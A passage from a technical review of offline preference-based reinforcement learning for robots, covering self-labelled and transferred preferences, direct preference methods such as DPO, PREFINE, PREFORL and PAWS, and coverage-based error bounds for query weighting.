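The reward model that overrated flinging the kettle would predict a 95% probability that a fling is preferred to a lift. If the learner uses that probability as the label, the label matches the prediction and training on the pair changes nothing. But if it rounds the label up to 1, the label exceeds the prediction by 0.05, and each update raises the fling's predicted reward further above the lift's. Discarding uncertain labels would not remove this pair, because the model is confident about it.

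The self-made labels are also hard to correct later. Suppose the fling wins all 100 of them against the lift, and a person then compares the two ten times and picks the lift every time. The fling still has 100 wins out of 110, so the best fit puts it ahead by $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. The ten human answers alone would have put the lift far ahead.

Labels on counterfactual trajectories can help if they use information beyond the reward model's own predictions, such as a rule that two trajectories should get the same score. SURF, which uses its reward model to label extra pairs, did not consistently beat PEBBLE in Hu and colleagues' comparison.

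### Labels borrowed from other tasks

Human answers about other tasks are a more independent source of labels. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 human labels from each of a few source tasks, such as closing a drawer or a window, to train a robot on a new task that has no labels of its own.

The method runs as follows:

1. A network turns each segment into a short list of numbers, and a second network compresses the difference between the two lists of a pair.
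2. Optimal transport, a technique for matching two sets of points, pairs comparisons in the new task with comparisons in the source tasks that play a similar role.
3. The matched source labels vote, in proportion to the strength of the match, for a win, a loss or a tie.
4. The option with the most votes becomes the label, and its weight multiplies the pair's term in the Bradley–Terry loss.

The weight of pair $j$ is

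$$w_j=\max_y \bar p_{j,y}\times\exp\!\left(-\frac{D_j}{\bar D}\right),$$

where $\bar p_{j,y}$ is the share of the vote for label $y$. The error $D_j$ measures how badly the second network, trained only on source tasks, reconstructs the pair, and $\bar D$ is its average on the source pairs. With 80% of the vote and twice the average error, the weight is $0.8\times e^{-2}$, or 0.11. With three options, the winning share is at least one third, so agreement can change the weight by a factor of three at most. An unfamiliar pair can lose nearly all its weight.

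Wang and colleagues removed the weighting in an ablation with five runs per task. Performance fell slightly on the easier tasks and more on cube stacking and a walking robot. They attribute the larger drops to source tasks that contain few examples of the decisive behaviour, which makes more of the borrowed labels unreliable. Removing the learned representation reduced performance more overall. On a real robot arm, the full method stacked cubes in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 2 for an earlier transfer method.

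The weight reduces the influence of doubtful labels but does not correct them. It also does not remove the exaggeration from assumed labels. A vote of 73% becomes a certain win with a weight of 0.73, and on its own that label still pushes the fitted difference towards infinity. Using the vote shares as soft labels would avoid this.

PrefO2O trains its policy online, in simulation, and the pairs it labels come from runs of the current policy rather than counterfactual trajectories. Its weights reflect how far to trust a label, not how much the pair matters to the policy. As with QPA, acting online would bring an overrated fling into the pool of pairs to be labelled. With a fixed log, a dynamics model would have to generate the fling first, so the borrowed label would depend on the rollout's accuracy as well as the match between tasks.

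## Counterfactual trajectories and weights in policy learning

Some methods train the policy directly on preferences without first fitting a reward model, so they don't optimise the policy towards behaviour that a flawed reward model scores too highly. But labels on recorded behaviour still provide little information about unrecorded actions, and the policy may come to favour those actions.

### From a reward to a probability ratio

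Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) starts from the cautious objective of two-step learning, the return $R(\tau)$ minus $\beta$ times the distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the policy could choose whole trajectories freely, the best solution would be

$$\pi^*(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the return gives

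$$R(\tau)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}+\beta\log Z.$$

$Z$ is the same for any two trajectories from the same starting state, so it cancels out of the difference in return. The transition probabilities cancel too, because they are the same under both policies. This leaves a sum over the actions,

$$h_\pi(\tau)=\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

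Putting $\beta h_\pi$ into the Bradley–Terry model in place of the fitted return gives the direct preference loss. With $\tau_i^+$ for the preferred trajectory, $\tau_i^-$ for the other and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, the loss is

$$L_w(\pi)=-\sum_i w_i\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\pi(\tau_i^+)-h_\pi(\tau_i^-)]\big).$$

Suppose training has doubled the probability of each of the three actions in the lifting segment and halved that of each action in the hovering segment. Then $h_\pi$ is 2.08 for lifting and −2.08 for hovering. With $\beta=0.1$, the predicted chance that a person prefers the lifting segment is 0.60, and with $\beta=1$ it is 0.98.

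The query weight $w_i$ multiplies the pair's term in the loss, as it does when fitting a reward model. In two-step learning, a pair with a weight of 0 has no influence on the reward model, but its recorded runs can still help train the policy. When the policy is trained directly on preferences, those runs drop out of training altogether. The loss has the same exponential tail as the reward model's loss, so long training can remove the effect of the weights.

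The derivation is exact for whole trajectories when each action determines the next state. With random transitions, the trajectory also depends on chance, which the policy cannot control. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) avoids this difficulty by assuming that people judge a segment by its advantage, which is how much better its actions are than what the best policy would achieve on average from the same states. If the best policy also earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied, an action's advantage equals a constant times the logarithm of its probability under that policy. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives a similar loss without a reference policy.

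Both losses depend only on a difference, so if the lifting and hovering segments each become a thousand times less likely, the predicted preference is still 0.60, and the policy can move the lost probability to flinging the kettle. *Contrastive Preference Learning* describes this problem for finite logs, where many policies reach the same loss, including some that strongly favour unrecorded actions. To fix this, it multiplies the log-probability of the losing segment by a factor below 1, so that making both segments less likely raises the loss.

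Another remedy is to compare trajectories that the policy itself produces. *OffSeeker* (2026) does this for a language model that carries out research tasks. The model attempts each task several times, and another language model scores the attempts. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst yields about 21,000 pairs for DPO. This works because the model can run its tasks before training, which a robot with only a fixed log cannot do.

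### PREFINE: the policy's own actions at recorded states

Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026), in *PREFINE*, adapt DPO to make an existing policy safer without running it. They use logs in which every step has a reward and a cost, such as a penalty for moving too fast. The method works as follows:

1. Train the reference policy to imitate high-reward runs, whatever their cost.
2. Split the log at a limit on total cost. Take 100 low-cost, high-reward runs as the preferred set and 20 high-cost runs as the non-preferred set.
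3. At each state of a preferred run, draw an action from the policy in training and assume that it is worse than the recorded action.
4. At each state of a non-preferred run, draw an action in the same way and assume that it is better.
5. Update the policy on these pairs with the direct preference loss for single actions, plus an imitation term for the preferred runs. Then return to step 3.

The procedure needs no simulator because the "counterfactual trajectory" keeps every recorded state and changes only the actions. For example, if the policy's action at one step would have thrown the kettle, the next state still has the kettle in the gripper. PREFINE therefore avoids the errors that accumulate in a rollout, but it provides no information about which states the policy's actions would lead to.

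Verma and colleagues present the method as a way to use human preferences, but nobody compares the pairs in their experiments. Instead, the runs are sorted by a numerical cost, and the pairs inherit their labels from the runs. They acknowledge that some labels will be wrong, and track label mismatches during training. The share of mismatches fell from about 70% to 62% on a simulated running robot, and from 54% to 38% on a walking robot. If mismatches are false labels, most of the running robot's labels were wrong throughout. However, the paper defines a mismatch as a case where one member of a pair is safe and the other unsafe, which is what a correct label requires, so it is hard to know what the percentages mean.

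A short calculation, which the paper does not make, suggests what the sampled actions contribute. For actions drawn from the policy itself, the gradient of the log-probability averages zero:

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)=\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=0.$$

When fine-tuning starts, the policy equals the reference, so every pair has the same strength in the loss and the sampled actions cancel out on average. The first updates make recorded safe actions more likely and recorded unsafe ones less likely. Later, the loss pushes down hardest on sampled actions whose probability has risen most since the start, and pushes up those whose probability has fallen. The sampled actions therefore pull the policy back towards the reference, assuming the gradient does not pass through the sampling step. All the information about safety comes from the recorded runs.

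The abstract claims a reduction of over 60% in "constraint violations and catastrophic failures", and the introduction gives a range of 60% to 92%. Neither defines the measure or states the baseline. The results for individual tasks are clearer, with average cost between 73% and over 99% lower than the reference policy's on the 12 tasks. The table averages the paper's figures over those tasks, with cost scaled so that values up to 1 are within the limit.

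| Policy | Reward | Cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.87 | 5.65 | 0 of 12 |
| Imitation of the preferred runs | 0.57 | 2.14 | 6 of 12 |
| Preference learning without the imitation term | 0.44 | 0.96 | 7 of 12 |
| SafeDICE, a safe imitation method | 0.54 | 0.69 | 10 of 12 |
| PREFINE | 0.65 | 0.36 | 11 of 12 |

PREFINE has the best balance in the table, but the claim that it maintains the original reward is too strong. Average reward fell by about a quarter, and on one task, where a ball has to roll quickly, it fell from 0.95 to 0.41. PREFINE took about 1.5 hours to train on the walking task, compared with more than ten for SafeDICE.

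### PREFORL: failures made from successes

*Preference-Based Policy Optimization from Sparse-Reward Offline Dataset* (Qiu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) addresses tasks where the reward shows only whether a run succeeded. In these tasks, value estimates are often too optimistic about behaviour that the dataset barely covers. The paper's method, PREFORL, avoids value estimates and instead contrasts successful runs with recorded failures and with synthetic behaviour outside the dataset.

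According to a third-party summary, Paper Notes' *Preference-based Policy Optimization from Sparse-reward Offline Dataset*, PREFORL takes a successful run, samples some of its steps in order, and makes two kinds of worse copy. One adds random noise to every action. The other replaces each action with the one recorded at the most similar state in a failed run. Both keep the states of the successful run, so again there is no simulation. PREFORL then trains the policy with the loss of Hejna and colleagues, treating the original as preferred to the copies. By this account, failed runs affect training only through the replacement actions.

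The noisy copies make the loss a strict form of imitation. Suppose a successful run pushed the cup with a force of 5, and the copies use 4 and 6. The loss penalises a policy that favours 6, because it gives that copy a higher probability than the original. The loss is lowest when the policy's probability peaks at 5 and falls steeply on both sides, which leaves little probability for unrecorded actions.

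The method assumes that the noisy copies are worse than the originals. Paper Notes points out that this assumption can fail when a task has several equally good solutions. It can also fail when the successful run was inefficient, because noise may shorten a detour. When the noise is very small, the original and the copy have nearly the same return, so labeling the original as better with full certainty exaggerates the difference. Borrowing actions from failed runs carries a separate risk, because some of those actions may be good. If a failed run grasped the kettle perfectly and dropped it ten seconds later, PREFORL may borrow the grasp and mark it as a mistake.

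These errors do little harm if the recorded successes are already about as good as the task allows, because the policy loses little by avoiding equally good alternatives. If the successes are mediocre, the same labels steer the policy away from improvements. *PROF* (2025) makes a similar assumption to rank candidate reward functions for imitation learning. It adds noise to expert demonstrations and assumes that the originals are better, which is a safer assumption because noise is more likely to spoil an expert's run than one that merely succeeded.

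### PAWS: weights without counterfactuals

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, weight recorded segments and generate no trajectories, so their results show what weighting can do alone. PAWS first fits an advantage function $A$ to the labels with the Bradley–Terry loss. It then looks for the distribution of segments with the highest average advantage that stays within a set distance of the data distribution $b$. The solution has the same exponential form as the one behind DPO:

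$$p^*(\tau)\propto b(\tau)\,e^{A(\tau)/\lambda}.$$

Dividing by $b(\tau)$ gives each segment an importance weight proportional to $e^{A(\tau)/\lambda}$. The policy learns by imitating the recorded segments with these weights, but the labelled queries all count equally. Overrating a behaviour such as flinging therefore affects the policy only if the log contains an example of it.

The temperature $\lambda$ determines how selective the weights are. For four segments with advantages of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the effective sample size is 3.7 with $\lambda=4$, 2.1 with $\lambda=1$ and 1.3 with $\lambda=0.5$. In PAWS, the user instead picks a target effective sample size, such as 10% of the data, and the algorithm finds the temperature that produces it. A target of 10% worked best among the tested values with 500 labels, but a substantially larger share was better with 50 labels, which suggests that the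 absolute number of effective samples matters more than the percentage.

Every step in a segment gets the same weight, because the labels constrain only the segment's total advantage. A total of 1 over two steps could be 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2, and both would fit the labels equally well. Weighting each step by its estimated advantage would depend on this arbitrary split. The table shows average success rates on ten Meta-World tasks. Preference Transformer is an earlier method that fits a reward before training the policy.

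| Method | 50 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| Contrastive Preference Learning | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| PAWS with a weight for each step | 44% | 63% |
| PAWS | 51.6% | 78.2% |

PAWS would reduce to plain imitation if its weights were equal, so comparing the two is close to an ablation of the weights. PAWS beat imitation by 21 points with 500 labels but by only five with 50, where Contrastive Preference Learning did worse than imitation. Ten people who were not authors also labelled 50 pairs for each of two tasks. PAWS with a simpler network succeeded in 56% of button presses and 86% of door openings, compared with 45% and 74% for imitation.

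The data suited segment weights. Equal numbers of runs came from four policies of different skill, so a segment was usually good or bad throughout, and simply giving more weight to the best policy's segments would already help a great deal. Taranovic and colleagues say that weights for single steps would probably do better if good and bad actions alternated within a segment.

### Whether the counterfactual actions help

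The three methods correct different faults.

| Method | Unrecorded behaviour | Basis for calling it better or worse | What the method corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREFINE | The current policy's actions at recorded states | The cost of the recorded run | Costly habits of the reference policy |
| PREFORL | Noisy or borrowed actions at recorded states | An assumption | Probability on failing or unrecorded actions |
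| PAWS | None | No such judgement | Poor segments counting as much as good ones |

No published experiment isolates the effect of PREFINE's sampled counterfactual actions. The ablation removes only the imitation term, and without it cost fell further but the return collapsed within 10,000 steps. Verma and colleagues also tried using actions from similar states in the opposite set, with sampled actions when there was no match, but they report only that label mismatches increased. A better test would drop the sampled actions, keep the updates on recorded safe and unsafe actions, and add an ordinary penalty for distance from the reference policy. If this worked as well, the counterfactual actions would only be an indirect way to apply that penalty.

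PREFORL uses much the same loss as Contrastive Preference Learning but contrasts successes with synthetic failures instead of recorded ones. On a log with poor coverage of a robot hand opening a door, Contrastive Preference Learning scored 3.6 and PREFORL scored 16.3. On a log of a simulated hopping robot, Contrastive Preference Learning never succeeded, while PREFORL succeeded 98% of the time. On expert data for moving an object with the hand, they scored almost the same, at 110.2 and 111.2 respectively. These scores, taken from Paper Notes, fit the claim that synthetic failures help when the log has poor coverage.

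However, PREFORL also compares two actions at the same state, whereas a recorded success and a recorded failure usually pass through different states, so the gain could come from this closer match. Training with only the borrowed actions would help separate the two explanations, but Paper Notes lists no such ablation. It lists tests of the amount of noise, the ratio of copies to originals, the segment length and the weight on the losing segment, and reports stable performance across all of them.

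In another test, robot arms learned from images and expert demonstrations alone. PREFORL outperformed imitation on nearly all of 16 tasks, scoring 73.3 against 49.0 on peg insertion, for example. The data contained no failed runs, so the noisy copies were presumably the only failures available. This makes the test the most direct evidence that synthetic failures improve a policy. However, the evidence comes from expert data, where noise is most likely to make a run worse.

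## How weighting changes the error of the learned policy

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of relevance-based query weights on the final policy. However, several theorems bound the policy error when all queries have equal weight. We can combine these bounds with the policy-error identity to work out how weighting would change the error.

### The guarantee with equal weights

The pessimistic method of Zhan and colleagues plans for the worst reward model in the set

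$$\mathcal R=\{\,r : L(r)\le L(\hat r)+\zeta\,\},$$

where $L$ is the unweighted loss and $\hat r$ the model that minimises it. With $\zeta=3$, a model stays in the set if it gives the recorded answers at least $e^{-3}$, or 5%, of the probability that the best-fitting model gives them. The learned policy is

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\,\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\big(J_r(\pi)-J_r(\mu_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

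where $J_r$ is the expected return under reward model $r$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution of the reference trajectories.

The coverage coefficient compares two kinds of error. Let $D_r(\tau)$ be the true return of a trajectory minus its return under $r$. For a comparison policy $\pi_c$,

$$C_r=\sup_{r}\frac{\mathbb E\big[D_r(\tau_c)-D_r(\tau_{\text{ref}})\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[(D_r(\tau_0)-D_r(\tau_1))^2\big]}},$$

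or zero if this is negative. The numerator is the error from the policy-error identity, with reference trajectories in place of the learned policy's. The denominator is the typical error on recorded pairs $(\tau_0,\tau_1)$. If some reward model is typically off by 0.5 on recorded pairs and by 5 on pairs of a comparison trajectory and a reference trajectory, the coefficient is at least 10.

With $N$ labels, the policy error is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

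$$C_r\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the reward class, $c$ is a constant, and $\kappa$ is the factor from Sim-OPRL's bound that is large when some answers are nearly certain. A coefficient of 10 therefore requires 100 times as many labels as a coefficient of 1. The theorem assumes that the class contains the true reward and that the transition probabilities are known.

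The coefficient does not include the learned policy's own trajectories, because the method scores each policy pessimistically, using the lowest score that any reward in the set gives it. With high probability the set contains the true reward, in which case the learned policy's worst-case score cannot exceed its true score. If the labels are consistent with flinging the kettle being worth either 12 or 0, the method scores it as 0. If the reference trajectories are the recorded ones, the learned policy does at least as well as the log's average, because the coefficient is zero when the comparison policy and the reference coincide.

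### Recorded comparisons that reveal nothing

A log can contain every useful action and still be useless for preference learning. Suppose each run consists of a grasp and a lift, and each movement can be slow or quick. Half the recorded runs combine a slow grasp with a quick lift, and the rest combine a quick grasp with a slow lift. Now consider two possible rewards:

- Every slow movement earns 1 and every quick one earns 0.
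- Every quick movement earns 1 and every slow one earns 0.

Under both rewards, every recorded run has a return of 1, so people choose between the runs at random. Their labels fit both rewards equally well, no matter how many they provide. But two slow movements earn 2 under one reward and 0 under the other, so a learner that has to pick a policy may be wrong by 2.

Each movement appears in half the runs, so the best policy takes no single step more than twice as often as the log does. Zhan and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that coverage of single steps is not enough, even when the return is a sum of step rewards. They also prove that if $C$ is the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the best policy and its probability in the log, then for large $N$ no method can guarantee a policy error below the order of $\sqrt{(C-1)/N}$.

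### Covering steps instead of whole runs

Suppose the behaviour policy picks each of two actions half the time, the new policy picks the first action 70% of the time, and actions do not affect later states. The largest ratio for a single step is 1.4. Over 50 steps, the largest ratio for a whole trajectory is $1.4^{50}$, or about 20 million.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, found a way to pay only for the single-step ratio. Their key lemma limits how much errors on recorded returns can grow when the policy changes. In the sharper version that Ren and Xie use, any per-step error $g(s,a)$ satisfies

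$$\Big(\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t g(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big)^2\le H\,C_{sa}(\pi)\;\mathbb E_{\pi_b}\Big[\Big(\sum_t g(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $C_{sa}$ is the largest single-step ratio and $H$ the number of steps. If the fitted return is typically off by 0.1 on recorded runs, the error in the new policy's expected return is at most $0.1\sqrt{50\times1.4}$, or 0.84. The same calculation with the whole-trajectory ratio gives about 450.

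This is consistent with the example of slow and quick movements, where the two rewards agree on every recorded run but differ by 2 on a run with two slow movements, because the log in that example breaks one of Ren and Xie's assumptions. They assume that a single behaviour policy produced the log and chose each action from the current state alone. If the state does not record how the arm grasped the kettle, such a policy would choose the lift independently of the grasp. A quarter of the runs would then contain two slow movements, and we could use labels on those runs to identify the right reward. If the state does record the grasp, a policy can produce the example's log, but single-step coverage fails because the log contains no slow lift after a slow grasp.

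The assumption matters in practice because many logs pool data from several sources. For example, one operator may always grasp slowly and lift quickly while another does the reverse. Pooling their data produces the uninformative log, even though each operator follows a simple policy.

Ren and Xie's guarantee also requires that the class of value functions can represent the result of one planning step from any of its members, for every candidate reward model. The constants for the comparison model depend on the range of returns, which grows with $H$, so longer runs may weaken the guarantee more than the factor of $H^2$ suggests.

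The return must also be a sum of step rewards. Ren and Xie show what can happen otherwise with a task that counts as a success only if every step succeeds. Even with deterministic transitions and a single-step ratio of at most 2, the worst-case policy error after $n$ scored runs is at least

$$\tfrac14\big(1-n\,2^{1-H}\big).$$

With 20 steps and 1,000 runs, this is still 0.2495 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is about scores rather than comparisons, but it is a reason for caution in tasks where a person rejects the whole run because of one spill.

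### Pessimism that is feasible to compute

Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their planning step is computationally hard in general, since it must find the worst reward model for every policy it considers. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the explicit set of reward models with a game. Their method, APPO, works as follows:

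1. Fit a reward model $\hat r$ to the labels, and a dynamics model to the log.
2. Find a reward that makes the current policy look bad compared with the log, with a penalty for disagreeing with $\hat r$ about differences in return between recorded trajectories.
3. Move the policy a little towards actions with a high value under this reward, then return to step 2.

In step 2, APPO searches over value functions and works out the reward each one implies. Both players can therefore be neural networks trained by gradient descent on the logged data, without simulated runs. The guarantee covers the average of the policies from all rounds, not the last policy.

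The drawback is that APPO needs more data. Halving the policy error requires 16 times as many unlabelled trajectories under APPO's bound and four times as many under Zhan and colleagues' bound. Both bounds require four times as many labels. Whether the bounds match in the number of labels, as Kang and Oh write, depends on how one measures coverage. With the whole-trajectory ratio $C$, the number of labels grows with $C^2$ for APPO and at worst with $C$ for Zhan and colleagues.

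| Source | Behaviour that the log must cover | Unit of coverage | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | The comparison policy | Reward errors on pairs, at worst whole trajectories | Hard in general |
| Jia and colleagues | Every candidate policy | Single steps | One reward fit, then any offline algorithm |
| Ren and Xie | The best policy | Single steps | A joint search over rewards and values in every round |
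| Kang and Oh | The best policy | Whole trajectories | Gradient training |

Jia and colleagues require coverage of every candidate policy because they fix the reward model before training the policy. Training could then produce any of the candidates, including one that scores highly because of an error in the reward model. They note that pessimism, with a separate reward model for each policy, can relax this requirement.

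### The weighted error, term by term

None of these theorems includes query weights. The following bound with weights is derived from the policy-error identity and standard inequalities, and is not a published result.

Suppose the learner sets the weights using simulated pairs that compare a policy $\pi_c$ with the current learned policy $\pi_0$. It refits the reward with these weights and trains a new policy $\hat\pi$ in the learned dynamics model. True and fitted returns lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the labelled queries cover the target distribution. Then

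$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\kappa\sqrt{\tfrac12(A+S+B)}\;+\;6R_{\max}H\varepsilon_T\;+\;2R_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi_0,\hat\pi).$$

The square root comes from converting excess prediction loss into error in return. If the reward model predicts a probability of $\hat p$ for an answer whose true probability is $p$, its expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least $2(p-\hat p)^2$, and its estimate of the difference in return is off by at most $\kappa|p-\hat p|$.

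The **approximation error** $A$ is the extra loss on the target pairs that even the best reward model in the class has. It is zero if the class contains the true reward. Otherwise, the weights are meant to reduce the extra loss on the target pairs to $A$. No theorem gives the size of $A$ for a real reward model.

**Sampling error.** $S$ comes from the limited number of labels. For a class of $|\mathcal R|$ reward models and a largest possible loss of $\ell_{\max}$ per pair, Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on averages, gives

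$$S\approx 2\,\ell_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb E[w^2]\,\log(2|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

plus a term with the largest weight that shrinks faster as $n$ grows. For weights with an average of 1, $n/\mathbb E[w^2]$ is roughly the effective sample size. Ackermann and colleagues' theorem bounds the same error through the largest weight instead of the average squared weight.

Weighting is worthwhile when it cuts the misspecification loss by more than it raises the loss from sampling. With $d$ parameters, sampling raises the loss by roughly $d/2n$ without weights and $d/2n_{\text{eff}}$ with them. For ten parameters and 1,000 labels, which the weights reduce to an effective 200, weighting adds about 0.02 to the sampling loss per comparison. With 60 labels and an effective 12, it adds about 0.33. Giving both answers equal probability every time results in a loss of only 0.69, so the reward class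 would have to be very poor for weighting to help with so few labels.

**Ratio error.** If the learner uses estimated weights $\hat w$ in place of the correct ones,

$$B=2\,\ell_{\max}\,\mathbb E|\hat w-w|,$$

with both sets of weights scaled to an average of 1. Errors in the ratios change the target. Suppose flings should make up 30% of the total weight, but underestimated ratios give them 20%. The reward model then fits the wrong mixture of pairs, and more labels will not correct it. In a class that contains the true reward, even this does no harm in the long run, as long as all the weights stay positive.

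**Dynamics error.** Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the largest total variation distance between the predicted and true next state. This error affects the simulated trajectories of both policies in the target. It also affects planning, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the model rather than in the real kitchen. With $\varepsilon_T=0.01$ and 50 steps, the dynamics term is $3R_{\max}$, which exceeds any possible policy error, so the bound is useless. With five steps, the term is $0.3R_{\max}$. For the unweighted method with unknown transitions, Zhan and colleagues prove that the dynamics add an error of order $Hr_{\max}C_P/\sqrt N$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest return and $C_P$ compares the model's errors on the comparison policy's behaviour with its errors on the log. Their bound has no corresponding term for the learned policy because their method is pessimistic about the dynamics.

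Refitting the reward changes the policy, so the learned policy's trajectories may no longer resemble those used to set the weights. If 10% of the trajectory distribution moves, the policy-change term in the bound is $0.2R_{\max}$. A penalty on the KL distance from $\pi_0$ limits the move. Total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so a KL distance of 0.02 keeps the move within 10%. Without this limit, the new policy may share no trajectories with the old one, and the bound again becomes useless. Jia and colleagues' proven result for equal weights has a corresponding requirement, that the log cover every candidate policy.

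| Source of error | Effect of weighting | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified reward class | Can fall on the target pairs | Reasoning; its size is unknown |
| Too few labels | Grows with the average squared weight | Ackermann and colleagues' theorem, for the largest weight |
| Estimated ratios | Arises only with weights | Reasoning |
| Learned dynamics | Distorts the target as well as planning | Zhan and colleagues' theorem, for planning with equal weights |
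| Policy change | Can make the weights irrelevant | Reasoning; Jia and colleagues' theorem covers equal weights |

### What weights can do to coverage

The weighted bound assumes that the labelled queries cover the target distribution. If a share $u$ of the target has probability zero in the data, computing the importance weights for those pairs would mean dividing by zero, and the bound grows by $2R_{\max}u$. With returns from 0 to 10 and 30% of the target uncovered, the bound grows by 6. The reward model may still be right about the missing pairs, but only if its functional form happens to extend correctly from the recorded pairs.

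In the log of slow and quick movements, both candidate rewards predict 50% for every recorded pair, so they have the same loss however its terms are weighted. A poor choice of weights can also cause this problem. If an operator chose the speed of each movement independently, the log would contain all four combinations, but giving zero weight to runs with two slow or two quick movements would make it as uninformative as the first log.

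Exact importance weights can also lose the advantage of single-step coverage. For the policy that picks the first action 70% of the time, the average squared weight of a 50-step pair is $1.16^{100}$, or about 2.8 million, so even a million labels would be too few. Ren and Xie's unweighted guarantee depends on a coverage coefficient of only 1.4 for the same policy. When the reward class is correct, weighting therefore makes the error depend much more strongly on coverage.

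A new label on a generated pair can provide information that reweighting cannot. Suppose a dynamics model simulates one run with two slow movements and another with two quick ones. Their returns differ by 2, so a person picks the better run 88% of the time, and the majority of five answers is right almost 99% of the time. If the state does not depend on the speed of the grasp, the log contains every step the simulation needs, even though it contains neither run. Sim-OPRL's theorem uses the same fact, since its coverage coefficient concerns only the dynamics.

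The label fills the gap in coverage, but it is useful only if the model is right that a slow lift works after a slow grasp. If the kettle would actually slip, the person has judged a run that cannot happen, and the error moves from the sampling term to the dynamics term.

Shorter comparisons are another option when people can judge them. Directly comparing a slow grasp with a quick one would separate the two rewards without any simulation. Zhan and colleagues analyse comparisons of single actions, assuming that people judge how well each action would turn out if the best policy took over afterwards, which would require considerable foresight. The factor $\kappa$ then depends on the largest advantage of an action instead of the largest return, which can make it much smaller on long tasks.

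### Reweighting as the policy moves

Since refitting the reward changes the policy, it seems natural to compute new weights and refit again. Nothing guarantees that this process will settle.

Reweighting can cycle in the example with trajectories A, B, C and D. With equal weights, the policy chooses D, and emphasising the comparison of C with D makes it choose A. If the learner then emphasises the comparison of A with B, it returns to the original fit and the policy chooses D again. The policy error alternates between 1 and 2, and the policy never chooses C, the best trajectory.

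Suppose a change of size $x$ in the policy changes the refitted reward by at most $a\,x$, and a change of size $y$ in the reward changes the trained policy by at most $c\,y$. Each round of refitting and retraining then multiplies the distance between successive policies by at most $ac$, so by a standard argument the process converges if $ac<1$. Clipping the weights lowers $a$, and a stronger penalty for leaving the behaviour policy lowers $c$. Enough clipping and a strong enough penalty always produce convergence, but the resulting policy may barely differ from the behaviour policy.

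Averaging the policies does not solve the problem either. Ren and Xie, like Kang and Oh, prove guarantees for an average over rounds. Averaging works there because each update is small and the fit to the labels does not change between rounds. In the example, an even mixture of A and D still has an error of 1.5.

Reusing the same labels in every round also means that the weighted loss is no longer an exactly unbiased estimate. After the first round, the policy depends on the labels, so the weights computed from it do too. Using fresh labels in each round would prevent this. Jia and colleagues take a similar precaution by fitting the reward on one half of the data and training the policy on the other. But with 60 labels and three rounds, each fit would have only 20 labels.

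### Whether benchmarks can show the effect

Weights affect the policy only through the reward, so they cannot improve a score that hardly depends on the reward. Shin and colleagues found such a score when they tested constant rewards on their hopping robot log. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that the problem is widespread. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward, and trained several offline algorithms on dozens of logs from D4RL and Meta-World. The policies were often better than both the behaviour policy and plain imitation, and some beat policies trained on the true reward.

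Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. A pessimistic algorithm avoids situations that the log does not cover, so it learns to stay within the recorded behaviour for as long as possible. They call this a survival instinct. In one example, an agent moves on a grid that contains a key and some lava. Recordings end early when the agent touches the lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. The longest runs are the successful ones, so an algorithm that assumes the worst about what was not recorded will head for the key whatever reward it receives. Robot logs have the same bias if the operator stops recording whenever the kettle spills.

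Li and colleagues prove that, with enough pessimism and data, the learned policy is close to the best one if either the reward is right or all the policies that stay within the log are good. But if the log favours bad behaviour, the bias may prevent even the right reward from producing a good policy.

"Reweighting Preference Queries with Counterfactual Trajectories in Offline Preference Learning" complicates the theory of coverage by concluding that the learned policy depends more on the reward when the log is broader. A broader log allows a better policy in principle, but it also contains more ways for the policy to go wrong. Weights are therefore least likely to show an effect on a benchmark with narrow, expert data, and a broad log of mixed quality is a better choice.

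Later work has begun to account for this. Kang and Oh tested APPO on logs from eight Meta-World tasks. Other researchers had selected these logs because training on them with random or constant rewards does not produce good policies. The table shows APPO's success rate averaged over the eight tasks, with five runs per task.

| Method | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary two-step method | 49.2% | 50.8% |
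| APPO | 53.9% | 56.1% |
| Same offline algorithm as the two-step method, true reward | 86.1% | 86.1% |

On these logs, the true reward gives results about 35 percentage points better than the ordinary learned reward, so there is plenty of room for improvement. Doubling the number of labels closed less than two points of that gap, so a shortage of randomly chosen labels is probably not the main obstacle. The main obstacle could be misspecification, in which case weights might help. But the labels may also lack the necessary information. The program that produced them declared a tie whenever two 25-step segments differed in return by 12.5 or less, which hides small differences however the learner weights the pairs.

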